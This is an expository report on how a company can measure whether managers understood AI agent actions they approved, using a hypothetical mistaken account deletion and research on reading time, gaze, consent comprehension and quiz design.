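In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch studied people signing up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service let it share users' data with their employers and with the NSA, a US intelligence agency. They also required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed these clauses.

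In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, 74% of people skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about 30 minutes to read. The average for the terms of service was 51 seconds, when reading them should have taken about 16 minutes.

The few people who declined the terms spent about 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted, but still far too little time to read them in full. One unacceptable clause is enough reason to refuse, whereas accepting with good reason requires knowing that there are none. A short reading time is therefore less worrying before a refusal than before an approval.

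A follow-up study had similar results. YFile, the news site of York University in Canada, reports that 77.6% of participants agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. In that study, 83.4% accepted terms that required them to provide a kidney or other "redundant organ".

These percentages do not predict how approvers behave, because an approval prompt is much shorter than a privacy policy and reading it is part of the manager's job.

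### Error rates when time flags careless answers

Survey researchers also deal with people who click without reading, and have measured how well answer times identify them. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues ran five experiments for *Careless responding detection revisited* (2024). In the first, 357 conscripts in Switzerland watched a five-minute video of a man presenting himself as a candidate for promotion, then answered 60 questions about his personality. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer carefully, to be careless on the last third, or to be careless throughout. They also told the careless groups to finish quickly without getting caught.

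The researchers compared answer time with other signs of carelessness, including agreement with absurd statements such as "I have never used a computer". They scored each method by how often it would rank a random careless person as more suspicious than a random careful one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

| Method | Careless on the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
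| Average time per question | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Three absurd statements | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Time and other indirect signs combined | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The fifth experiment produced similar scores for time alone, 0.68 and 0.92. Answer times therefore work well for identifying people who never read, but poorly for those who usually read and sometimes rush. Goldammer and colleagues advise caution with average times. A manager who reads carefully all morning and then clicks through the last few prompts before lunch would be hard to identify from an average.

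When set to flag 5% of careful people, the combined method caught 73% of those who were careless throughout. Suppose it worked equally well on approvals, and a tenth of a company's approvals were completely careless. Out of 1,000 approvals, it would flag 73 careless ones and 45 careful ones, so 38% of the flags would be wrong. A flag would be a good reason to ask the manager about the approval, but not to discipline them.

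*The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* notes that researchers also have not agreed on how short a time is too short. *Response Speed and Response Consistency as Mutually Validating Indicators of Data Quality* (2017) reports that people's answers become much less consistent when they spend less than a second per question. *Shifting norms, static behaviour*, a study of meat consumption, excluded anyone who spent less than 5 seconds on a text that should have taken about 13. The same proportion would give a minimum of about 17 seconds for the 180-word prompt, well above the manager's 9.

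### Looking without noticing

An eye tracker can show whether the approver was looking at the prompt. But people can look straight at something and not notice it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for small lumps. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average lump, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not see the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at its location. An accurate record of where someone looked therefore does not prove that they saw what was there.

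*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such research, describes experiments that used objects a doctor would want to know about, such as a large breast mass, as well as unrealistic ones like the gorilla in the lung scan, so the effect may matter for real mistakes. It also reports that radiologists who have noticed one abnormality can become less likely to notice another. Similarly, a manager who spots a wrong date in a prompt might correct it and miss the paying customers.

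In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of blindness with written text, which is closer to an approval prompt. They gave 90 doctors four radiology reports and three minutes to read and assess each one. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For some doctors it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75.0% of them noticed it. For the others it was a normal eye examination result in the middle of a passage about the spine, and only 21.7% noticed it.

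Every doctor had the same three minutes per report, so a time limit could not have separated those who noticed the sentence from those who didn't. Some may have noticed it without writing it down, which would make the true shares higher. Experience did not clearly help, since the difference between trainees and senior doctors was small enough to be due to chance.

A sentence such as "40 of these accounts have active subscriptions" is more like the eye examination than the television quote, because it sounds like an ordinary detail in a request about accounts. In the pilot test by Kates and colleagues, people easily found the inserted sentence once the researchers told them to look for it, so a prompt that asks the manager to check for active customers may work better than one that only mentions them.

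### Predicting comprehension from eye movements

Eye trackers record where someone looked, and can also record how long their eyes rested on each word and how wide their pupils were. Researchers have tried to predict from such data whether a reader understood.

In *LEXIC*, Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether someone would correctly answer a question about a passage they had just read. Their main data set contains 9,718 readings by 180 people, recorded with research-grade eye trackers. On the scale used in the survey experiments, where guessing scores 0.5, the model scored 0.554 for new people and 0.529 for new texts. When both the person and the text were new, as they often would be in an approval system, it scored 0.520, with results so varied that it may have been no better than chance. The best published models, which are much larger, score between 0.56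 and 0.63.

These scores are far too low to settle a dispute about one approval. Readers in the data set answered 81.2% of the questions correctly, so someone who ignored the eye movements and always predicted a correct answer would be right just as often.

Gaze data may be more useful for helping people read than for judging whether they understood. *GazeCopilot* (2025) describes an AI assistant that used developers' eye movements to infer which aspects of some code they found difficult, and rewrote only those. In a laboratory study, 25 developers understood code better and faster with it than with a standard assistant. Wrong guesses also do less harm in this use, because the assistant only makes an unnecessary change to some code, whereas a manager may lose their job if an examiner guesses wrong.

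### Clicks, questions and comments

Some of an approver's actions are better evidence of understanding than reading time or gaze, because they depend on what the request contains. The company might find these examples in the deletion case.

| What the manager did before deciding | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the list of accounts | They could have seen the entries | They closed it at once |
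| Searched the list for paid subscriptions | They suspected that the filter might catch customers | A checklist told them to search |
| Changed "24 months" to "36 months" | They read the filter and thought it too broad | They always ask for a longer period |
| Asked the agent whether any customers connect through their own programs | They knew how the mistake could happen | A colleague suggested the question |
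| Refused because 40 accounts had subscriptions | They found the problem | Someone else had warned them |

Opening the list is weak evidence of understanding, but the question about customers' own programs is much stronger, because few people would think to ask it unless they understood how the filter works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms track how often approvers edit or reject an agent's proposals and how long they take, and check the quality of a sample of their reviews. If approvals are only a formality, the agent is acting with more autonomy than the firm's policy allows.

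Comments can show a change in reviewers' habits that approval times don't show. In the data collected by Yu and colleagues, reviewers left an average of 1.01 comments on specific lines of code per review in the first tenth of reviews, and 0.79 in the last tenth. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely changed commented about as much as before. In the same projects, approval rates for code written by people fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

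The agents may have improved and left less to comment on. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality directly, so they can't rule this out. But practitioners interviewed and surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped reviews under time pressure. Habit is therefore at least a plausible part of the explanation.

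Bodkin and colleagues found a larger change in open-source AI projects when they compared code changes from 224 organisations in the first quarter of 2024 with those in the nine months to June 2026. For changes with no detectable AI use, the share that another person had reviewed held steady at about 80%, but human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate. For changes with detectable AI use, comments fell to 36% of that rate. An organisation that checked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have noticed little of this decline.

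Reviewers may be commenting about as much as before but have far more code to cover, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that they are working less. Among regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted grew to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate per line would have fallen to 35% of its earlier level, close to what Bodkin and colleagues observed. This comparison is rough because the figures cover different groups of contributors.

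Bodkin and colleagues propose tracking five kinds of evidence of attention: how concrete people's instructions to agents are, how much they question and redirect the agents, how often and how long they inspect the output, how accurate and complete the documentation is, and how they review code. Most of these measures require access to a company's internal records, and nobody has piloted them yet. They warn that "stable metrics are not evidence of good comprehension", and that a change in the metrics does not prove bad comprehension. They recommend using the metrics to decide which work to audit, then checking the metrics against the audit results.

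### Forced delays and scripted scrolling

A company that worries about 9-second approvals could disable the Approve button for the first 45 seconds. Some managers would probably read the prompt while they waited, which would help customers. But the company would lose its best evidence, because the log would show the same 45 seconds for a manager who read nothing as for one who read everything. It could keep some of that evidence by recording when each manager first clicked the disabled button. A manager who clicked after 9 seconds and again after 45 probably wasn't reading in between.

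Requiring approvers to scroll to the end has a similar weakness. A manager can drag the scroll bar down in a second, and a short script can scroll at reading speed, open the account list and wait a minute before approving. The log could make the script look more careful than a real reader who skips the familiar parts.

Gaming does not always work. In the first experiment by Goldammer and colleagues, the careless conscripts tried to avoid detection, but answer times still exposed most of those who were careless throughout. However, they had no scripts and little time to practise. Questions and corrections are harder to fake because they must fit the request, though a manager could ask a language model to write a suitable question. Goodhart's law applies to these traces too, so the company should not reward people for leaving them.

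### Monitoring approvers at work

Collecting this evidence means monitoring employees, which the law restricts. In the EU, the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose they serve. A company can easily justify storing two timestamps for each approval, but would struggle to justify filming managers' eyes all day, especially when models that use gaze predict comprehension poorly. Asking for consent may not solve the problem, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

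Employers also have to be open about what they collect. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man whose employer had monitored his messages and dismissed him for personal use of the internet at work. The Romanian courts had not established whether he knew in advance how extensive the monitoring would be, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. US rules vary by state. Illinois, for example, requires written consent before a private company collects scans of face geometry, a rule that could cover some webcam eye trackers.

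Staff may object even when the monitoring is legal. A fixed minimum time is unfair to fast readers and experts, and gaze data are meaningless for a blind manager who listens to prompts through a screen reader. The company can reduce this problem by comparing each person's reading time with their usual time and asking them for an explanation before drawing conclusions.

A harder objection is that the company created the haste it is measuring. That is another reason to record how many requests were waiting, and the company should shorten the queue before it blames anyone. Bodkin and colleagues want failures in their audits to have no effect on performance reviews, and the same rule would make sense here. It would also give managers less reason to run a scrolling script.

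Employees might accept some records more readily if they controlled them. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a research tool that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looked at and for how long. It stores this history with the text on the screen, and the developer can choose whether to send it to an AI assistant. A company could let managers keep a similar history of the prompts they read and produce it if someone disputed an approval. Managers would mostly produce histories that helped them, but some might withhold a history for privacy, so an examiner should not treat withholding as an admission that the manager never read the prompt.

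## What signed consent forms and comprehension questions show

A company can also find out what its approvers understand by asking them. Medical researchers have done this with clinical trial participants for decades, so trials are the best-measured case of people signing for something they may not have understood. Before a trial, a doctor or nurse explains the study to each participant, gives them an information sheet and asks them to sign a consent form. Other researchers then test what the participant thinks they agreed to.

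Nearly everyone in these studies had given consent, though a few groups had turned the trial down or answered the questions before signing. In one malaria vaccine study in Mali, 91% of the adults gave a fingerprint instead of a signature.

Trial participants also have far more time than the 9 seconds the manager spent on the deletion. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* (O' Sullivan, Feeney and colleagues, 2021), 169 participants in Ireland and the UK recalled how long their consent discussion had taken, and the median was 30 minutes.

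### What trial participants understood

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of 8 to 1,789 people. The table gives some of the averages. Randomization means chance decides which treatment each person gets, and a placebo is an inactive treatment that looks like the real one.

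| What the participant had to know | Share who knew it |
|---|---|
| They could leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% |
| What randomization is | 52.1% |

About a quarter of participants didn't know that they were in a research study. The table doesn't give the share who understood everything, but it can't be much higher than about half, the figure for the hardest item. Participants did worst on the ideas that set a trial apart from ordinary treatment. Similarly, a manager could know that a deletion removes accounts without knowing what is unusual about the one they are approving.

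Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in understanding over 30 years. They suggest that understanding may have reached its limit, that trials have become harder to explain, that researchers have not tried hard enough, or that their own analysis was too weak to detect a change.

The averages combine trials with very different results. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that had published their questionnaires. The share of people who understood randomization ranged from 10% in a study in Argentina to 96% in one group of a US study. In another malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85% of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural participants. Because the results vary so much, and because a deletion is much simpler to explain than a trial, these figures are a poor guide to how many managers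 would understand a deletion. But they do show that people often give a valid signature without understanding something important, even after a half-hour conversation.

### Tested and felt understanding

Some of the variation comes from the tests. One common instrument, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), has two parts. Part A tests facts about the trial and gives 100 points for a correct answer, 50 for "unsure" and 0 for a wrong one, then averages the scores across topics. Part B asks people to rate their own understanding from 1 to 5 and converts the average rating to the same scale:

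score = (average rating − 1) × 25

Atal, Dunne and colleagues gave an adapted Quality of Informed Consent (QuIC) questionnaire to 15 pregnant women in a diabetes trial in Ireland (*Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*, 2018). The women scored 72 on the knowledge test but rated their own understanding at 92. Thirteen of them wrongly thought that all the treatments in the trial were standard. If many of them chose "unsure", the 72 overstates their knowledge, because answering "unsure" to every question gives a score of 50.

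Fifteen women are too few to establish much, but larger studies found the same gap. In the Argentine study, 51.4% of 105 participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but 14.3% scored high when tested. In the survey by O’Sullivan and colleagues, 92% of participants said they had understood their study at least fairly well, while 56% of 115 research staff worried whether participants had understood complex information.

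A ticked box on the approval prompt that reads "I have read and understood this action" would show only that the manager felt they understood it, and probably not even that if they had to tick the box to continue.

The form of a question also affects the results. Tam and colleagues found that fewer people appeared to understand a study's purpose, or could name a risk, when they had to answer in their own words than when they chose from a list. A list lets people recognise the right answer or guess it. But with open questions, someone has to mark the answers, and a person who understands a risk may explain it badly.

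Tests also depend on memory. The later researchers asked, the fewer people could name a risk, and some studies waited as long as five years. Someone who fails such a test may have understood on the day they signed. An examiner who questions the manager a year after the deletion would have the same problem. The manager could also pass without having understood the deletion when they approved it, because by then they have probably heard about the 40 paying customers from the complaints.

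### Twenty questions in Botswana

One trial in Botswana required people to show that they understood it before joining, and kept testing them afterwards. The trial compared a short and a long course of a drug to prevent tuberculosis in people with HIV. *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) analysed 5,555 quizzes from 1,835 participants. Each quiz had the same 20 true-or-false statements, in English or Setswana, and people had to get at least 16 right to enrol. Those who failed discussed the trial with a nurse and tried once more. Eighty percent passed the first time and 19% the second time. The 25 people who failed twice could not enrol.

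A person who guessed every answer would have had only a 0.6% chance of passing. But someone who knew 12 answers and guessed the other eight needed only four correct guesses, and had about a 64% chance (163/256) of getting them. A second attempt would raise the chance of passing to 87%, even if the talk with the nurse taught them nothing.

The pass mark also gave every statement equal weight. A participant could get both statements about placebos and those about liver damage and nausea wrong and still enrol, as long as they knew things like the study's length and that they would have a chest X-ray. More than 95% of people got each of those two right at enrolment.

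The answer key had a mistake as well. One true statement in the English version was that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage. Eight translators who later checked the Setswana version agreed that it meant "This medication will help protect my liver", which was false. At enrolment, 54% of those who took the quiz in Setswana agreed with it. The clinic staff presumably marked this answer correct and marked disagreement wrong. Chaisson and colleagues corrected the key for their analysis, but by then the trial had enrolled everyone.

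On the second quiz, which people took between six months and about two years after enrolling, only 63% passed. The rate recovered to 72% on the third quiz and 76% on the fourth. Nurses went over the material after failed quizzes, so people may have relearned it, or just remembered the answers. Chaisson and colleagues also point out that people who understood the trial may have been more likely to stay in it.

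People remembered the procedures they had been through at the clinic but forgot the risks. Between the first and second quizzes, the odds of a correct answer more than tripled for the question about giving urine samples and fell by about 70% for the one about whether the drug could cause nausea. A manager who approves deletions every month could likewise become familiar with the procedure and lose track of what can go wrong.

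### What helps people understand

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomized trials of 54 attempts to improve understanding. The reviewers could combine the results of 22, using the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Better consent forms raised understanding by 1.73 on this scale, longer discussions by 0.53, and videos and other multimedia by 0.30, though the multimedia result could have been chance.

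The figure for forms is less impressive than it looks, because only 9 of the 22 rewritten forms in the full review significantly improved understanding. Three of the six longer discussions did. In one of those three, cancer patients who got an extra phone call from a nurse scored 83% on average, compared with 66% for patients who had no call.

There is less evidence for quizzes with feedback. The review found three tests, two of which had about 30 people or fewer and showed no significant gain. In the third, elderly volunteers who got anything wrong repeated the quiz, up to three times. They reached 89%, against 69% for the others, but they were answering questions they had already seen.

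A newer experiment suggests that a consent form of intermediate length works best. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a trial of a drug to prevent strokes. Each person read one of three forms, then answered 14 questions without being able to look back at it.

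| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

A drug company had used the long form in a real trial. The medium and short forms had simpler words, shorter sentences and tables. Because the medium form differed from the long one in so many ways, the experiment can't show which change helped most. But the short form was just as easy to read as the medium one, and its readers scored significantly lower, so cutting information seems to have reduced comprehension. Participants weren't deciding about real treatment and knew that questions would follow, so their scores may not match those of patients.

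The last row shows why it is risky to rely on people's own impressions of how well informed they are. Readers of the long form felt almost as well informed as readers of the medium form, although fewer than a third of the long-form readers knew the most common risk.

These results suggest that a prompt with plain wording and a small table of effects would help the manager understand the deletion better than one that is only shorter. They also suggest that talking to someone who knows the customers would help.

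### Measuring understanding and producing it

In teach-back, a nurse asks a patient to explain the trial in their own words, corrects any mistakes, and asks again. O’Sullivan and colleagues recommend that research staff consider it, and cite earlier work in which investigators seldom checked a patient's understanding at any point in the conversation. Their survey did not test whether teach-back works.

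The patient's first explanation measures what they understood from the form and the discussion. The correction then teaches them something, so their second explanation is better evidence that they can repeat the correction than that they understand the trial, especially if it comes a few seconds later. The same problem arises with a quiz that gives feedback. According to Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, the researchers in one malaria vaccine study originally meant their questionnaire to teach participants, not to collect data.

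A company has reason to use comprehension questions both to correct managers' misunderstandings and to record how well managers understand the prompts. If a manager gets a question about a deletion wrong, sees the correct answer and then refuses the request, the question has protected the customers the deletion would have affected. But if the log stores only the final, correct answers, an auditor will conclude that managers understand the prompts when many of them needed help. The system should therefore store the first answers separately and use new questions for a second attempt.

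### Live questions in cockpits and control rooms

Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators have to test understanding while a situation is changing. They measure situation awareness, which is most commonly defined as noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. An approver has to do something similar.

In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. Of the 38 measures they found, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) had the most supporting evidence. In SAGAT, a researcher freezes a simulation without warning, asks participants about the situation and compares their answers with those of experts who know all the facts. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, people in a flight simulator had to turn away from the displays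 to answer 38 questions over six freezes.

In the main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), people answer one question at a time while the task continues and the displays stay visible. The method measures response time as well as accuracy, and people can put off a question until they are ready.

Moens and colleagues report how often each method detected an expected difference, such as one between novices and experts. SAGAT detected it in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used SAGAT as intended. The rate was 64% for SPAM and 75% for a version of SAGAT for control rooms, though the latter figure comes from only four studies. Self-ratings also did badly, and seem to reflect people's confidence and workload more than their awareness.

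Reviewers disagree about how much the questions disturb the work. One review found that SPAM harmed performance or added to workload in 6 of 15 studies, and that SAGAT did so in none of 11. Other reviewers call SAGAT intrusive, and it is hard to use where nobody can stop the action, as in the tests on real roads that *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* considers. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a workable compromise from a military exercise. Twice a day, a quiz popped up on the staff's computers, and the exercise resumed once they had answered.

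An approval prompt has an advantage over all of these because the agent has already stopped. A question at that point delays the deletion by a minute but doesn't distract the manager from anything in motion. It does interrupt the manager's other work. If the manager can postpone questions, they may answer only at quiet times, and their answers would then overstate how well they understand requests on a busy morning.

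The company also has to decide whether to hide the prompt, as in SAGAT, or leave it visible, as in SPAM. Hiding it tests memory, which the manager doesn't need for this job. But if the prompt stays visible and contains the answers, the questions mostly test whether the manager can find a sentence. In an Italian study included in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review, people could search the consent form while they answered. When asked about the trial's benefits, those who found the right passage scored 96.6%, and those who didn't scored about 35%. It seems best to leave the prompt and the data visible and ask questions whose answers the manager has to work out from them.

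### Programmers tested on their own work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well people understood work they had just done with an AI system's help. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a software library none had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could produce the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

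Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The group with AI was not significantly faster.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%. Two others who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have been the ones who asked more questions. Still, all six handed in working code written by an AI system, and nobody could have told from the code who understood it.

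Results from other experiments differ on whether AI help reduces learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI. People who asked it to explain ideas gained the most. People who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. So a manager who asks an AI system to explain the deletion filter may well understand it better afterwards.

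Researchers have also begun to test people on what an agent did without them. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants reviewed an agent's completed tasks either as a chat or as a diagram of the steps. In some tasks, the agent had made a mistake, such as treating a fictional place on a CV as a real one in Europe. Participants with the diagram remembered more of the main steps and got 82% of the comprehension questions right, significantly more than those with the chat.

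### Four questions about the deletion

An approver's quiz can have one question for each of the four parts of understanding. The following invented questions are for the manager, whose company keeps no backup of deleted accounts.

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong options | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen to the accounts? | The software will delete them and their data | It will lock them; it will hide them from searches; it will archive them | A trial run on a copy of the database |
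| Which accounts are on the list? | Those with no login for 24 months | Those with no activity of any kind for 24 months; those with no payment for 24 months; those whose owners asked to leave | The filter the agent used |
| What could the company restore next week? | Nothing | Everything; the accounts without their data; only the paid accounts | The backup settings |
| Which customer would lose a service they still use? | One whose own program connects every night | One who logs in weekly; one who last logged in a year ago; one who cancelled three years ago | The list, compared with subscriptions and connection records |

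The wrong options should be mistakes that a reasonable person might make. "No activity of any kind" is the most useful one here because the word "inactive" suggests it, and a manager who picks it has misunderstood the filter in the way that harms the 40 customers.

With four options each, a manager who guesses has a 1 in 4 chance on every question. There is one way to get all four right and 12 ways to get exactly three right, out of 256 equally likely outcomes:

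P(at least 3 right) = (12 + 1) / 256 ≈ 5%

If 95% of managers who understand the deletion would answer at least three questions correctly, they are about 19 times as likely to pass as someone who guesses. Passing is therefore far better evidence of understanding than approving a sound request.

Few managers would guess every answer, though. A manager who knows the first two answers and guesses the other two passes if either guess is right, and the chance of that is 1 − (3/4)², or 44%. A manager who understands is only about twice as likely to pass. The company can reduce the 44% to 25% by requiring a correct answer to the last question, whatever the total. This would also avoid the weakness in the Botswana quiz, where easy answers could make up for not knowing the risks.

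Retries also weaken the test. A manager who guesses every answer on three attempts, each with new questions, has about a 15% chance of passing at least once.

### Who writes the questions

The agent should not write the answer key. If it has wrongly concluded that nobody uses the accounts, it would mark "none of them" as the correct answer to the last question, and the manager would have to agree with the mistake to pass. Hossain and colleagues recommend that approval prompts show the tool, file and recipient recorded by a separate monitor, and show where evidence is missing. The same rule works for answer keys. Software that the agent can't change should work out the answers from the filter, the database and the backup settings, and leave out any question it can't answer.

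A person still has to decide what to ask. Moens and colleagues note that writing good questions for SAGAT takes a detailed analysis of the task, and that researchers can't easily reuse them elsewhere. Someone who knows the customers could write a dozen general questions about deletions once, and the software could fill in the details for each deletion.

The last question in the table raises a harder problem. Anyone who knows enough to write it already knows that the filter catches paying customers, and should fix the filter instead of quizzing the manager. The question also reveals the danger, since a manager who had never thought about customers' own programs would learn about them from the answer options.

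The company can avoid part of this by asking the same general question about every deletion, such as how many accounts on the list have used the service in the past month, by any route. The software can calculate the answer even if nobody has noticed a problem, but the answer will be wrong if the software doesn't count connections from customers' programs. A manager who knew about those customers would then be marked wrong, like the people in Botswana who correctly doubted that the drug would protect their liver. Every question should let the manager write that the expected answers look wrong, and a person should read that comment before the deletion goes ahead.

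Wording can also disadvantage some managers. In Botswana, people who took the first quiz in English had about three times the odds of passing as those who took it in Setswana, after allowing for education. A company with staff in several countries should check that its quiz tests what managers know about the deletion rather than how well they read English.

### Copied answers and AI help

Shen and Tamkin had trouble getting honest answers even from paid volunteers who had no job at stake. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did, some of them on the quiz. The researchers moved to another recruitment service, where they could record people's screens, and saw no more AI use. In the recordings, though, people scrolled between questions to find hints in one that answered another,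 until the researchers put the questions on separate pages.

A manager could paste the prompt and all four questions into a chatbot in a few seconds, and a current model would probably answer them correctly. The logged answers would then be evidence of what the chatbot could work out rather than what the manager understood. Recording managers' screens might prevent this, but it would mean more surveillance. Managers can also share answers with each other, especially if every monthly deletion comes with the same questions. Changing the order of the options and taking the figures from the current list would make shared answers less useful.

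The company shouldn't ban AI help altogether, since a manager who asks for an explanation of the filter may learn something. It could let managers use whatever they like while they study a request, then ask them to answer the questions unaided. It would have to rely on their honesty, or ask some of them in person. Questions about altered facts are also harder to prepare for.

### How often to ask

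If each question takes 15 seconds, four questions add a minute to each approval, and a manager with 60 requests waiting would spend an hour on the questions alone. Reviewers are already short of time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, 69% of 202 respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. A manager who faces four questions on every request would soon learn to click through them as well, or to have a chatbot answer them.

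It would be more sensible to ask comprehension questions before every large or irreversible deletion and before a random few of the others, which is how an auditor chooses what to check. SAGAT is also more sensitive when researchers ask its questions at random moments rather than at the end.

When a manager fails the comprehension questions, the system should hold the deletion, show which answers were wrong, and offer to connect the manager with someone who knows the data. If most managers fail the same question, the company should check the prompt first, because the way information is presented can affect how well people understand it. People randomly assigned to read the 21-page consent form did much worse on the drug's most common risk than those assigned the 14-page form.

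## What counterfactual questions and oral examination show

A manager who can reread the approval prompt can answer many factual questions by finding the right sentence. Rereading helps less with counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen, or what the manager would decide, if a stated fact were different. The prompt describes only the actual request, so the manager has to work out the answer.

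### Questions about changed facts

Suppose the company asks, "A customer pays monthly but never logs in. Is the account deleted?" The answer is yes after 24 months without a login, because the filter ignores payments. A manager who remembers only "delete inactive accounts" would probably say no, since a paying customer doesn't sound inactive.

A guess at one yes-or-no question is right half the time, so the company should ask about several customers, including some who would keep their accounts.

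| Invented customer | Would the filter select the account? | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pays monthly and last logged in three years ago | Yes | The manager thinks payment counts as activity |
| Connects every night through their own program and last logged in four years ago | Yes | The manager thinks any use counts as activity |
| Cancelled three years ago, but logged in last month to download an invoice | No | The manager thinks the filter looks for former customers |
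| Has never paid and last logged in 20 months ago | No | The manager has the wrong cut-off, or thinks the filter targets free accounts |

Someone who guesses on the four yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right, and someone who always answers yes gets two right. Software can produce the answer key by copying an account, changing one field and running the filter on the copy.

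A manager who gets all four right can apply the filter, but may be following "no login for 24 months" mechanically, without seeing anything wrong with it. The company should also ask which of these deletions would be a mistake, and why. This tests whether the manager knows what would make the action wrong, which is the hardest part of understanding it.

Software can't calculate the answer to "Which fact would have made you refuse?" because the question is about the manager's own decision, but an examiner can compare the answer with the stored request. If the manager says that one paying customer on the list would have been enough, but the list had 40, the manager either didn't know about them or didn't act on the reason they now give. The company can also test the answer later by planting a request that contains the fact the manager named. If the manager approves that request too, the stated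 condition has little to do with how they decide.

### Predicting what an AI system will do

Researchers use similar questions to test whether explanations of AI systems help people understand those systems. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two such tests. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation, and predict the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and say what would have to change to produce a different one. For the deletion, a forward question would ask the approver whether the filter selects a particular customer, and a counterfactual question would ask what that customer could have done to keep the account.

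In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both kinds of test with 32 students. The students predicted the outputs of two types of program, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the counterfactual test, the researchers edited the inputs and asked the students what the program would output for the edited versions. Half of the edits left the output unchanged, so a student who always repeated the original output would be right only half the time.

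Before they saw any explanations, the students correctly predicted 63.1% of the program's outputs for edited inputs. They then tried the same items again with one of five kinds of explanation. Only one kind clearly helped in this test, by about 9.5 percentage points. Students also rated how well each explanation showed the program's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions, though their data could not rule out a modest link.

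Newer experiments use language models, which can explain their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a question and GPT-4's answer to it. The volunteers predicted how the model would answer an altered question, for instance whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car. They then saw the model's explanation and predicted again. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study was small, and the volunteers had already thought about the question before their second prediction, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, a manager who reads an agent's explanation could similarly become much more confident without understanding much more.

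How researchers altered the questions affected volunteers' accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, volunteers were right 82% of the time when the change was to a word such as "all" or "some", but only 36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, when it reversed an assumption behind the question. A company should therefore test its questions on people who know the data well. If they get a question wrong, the question is probably flawed.

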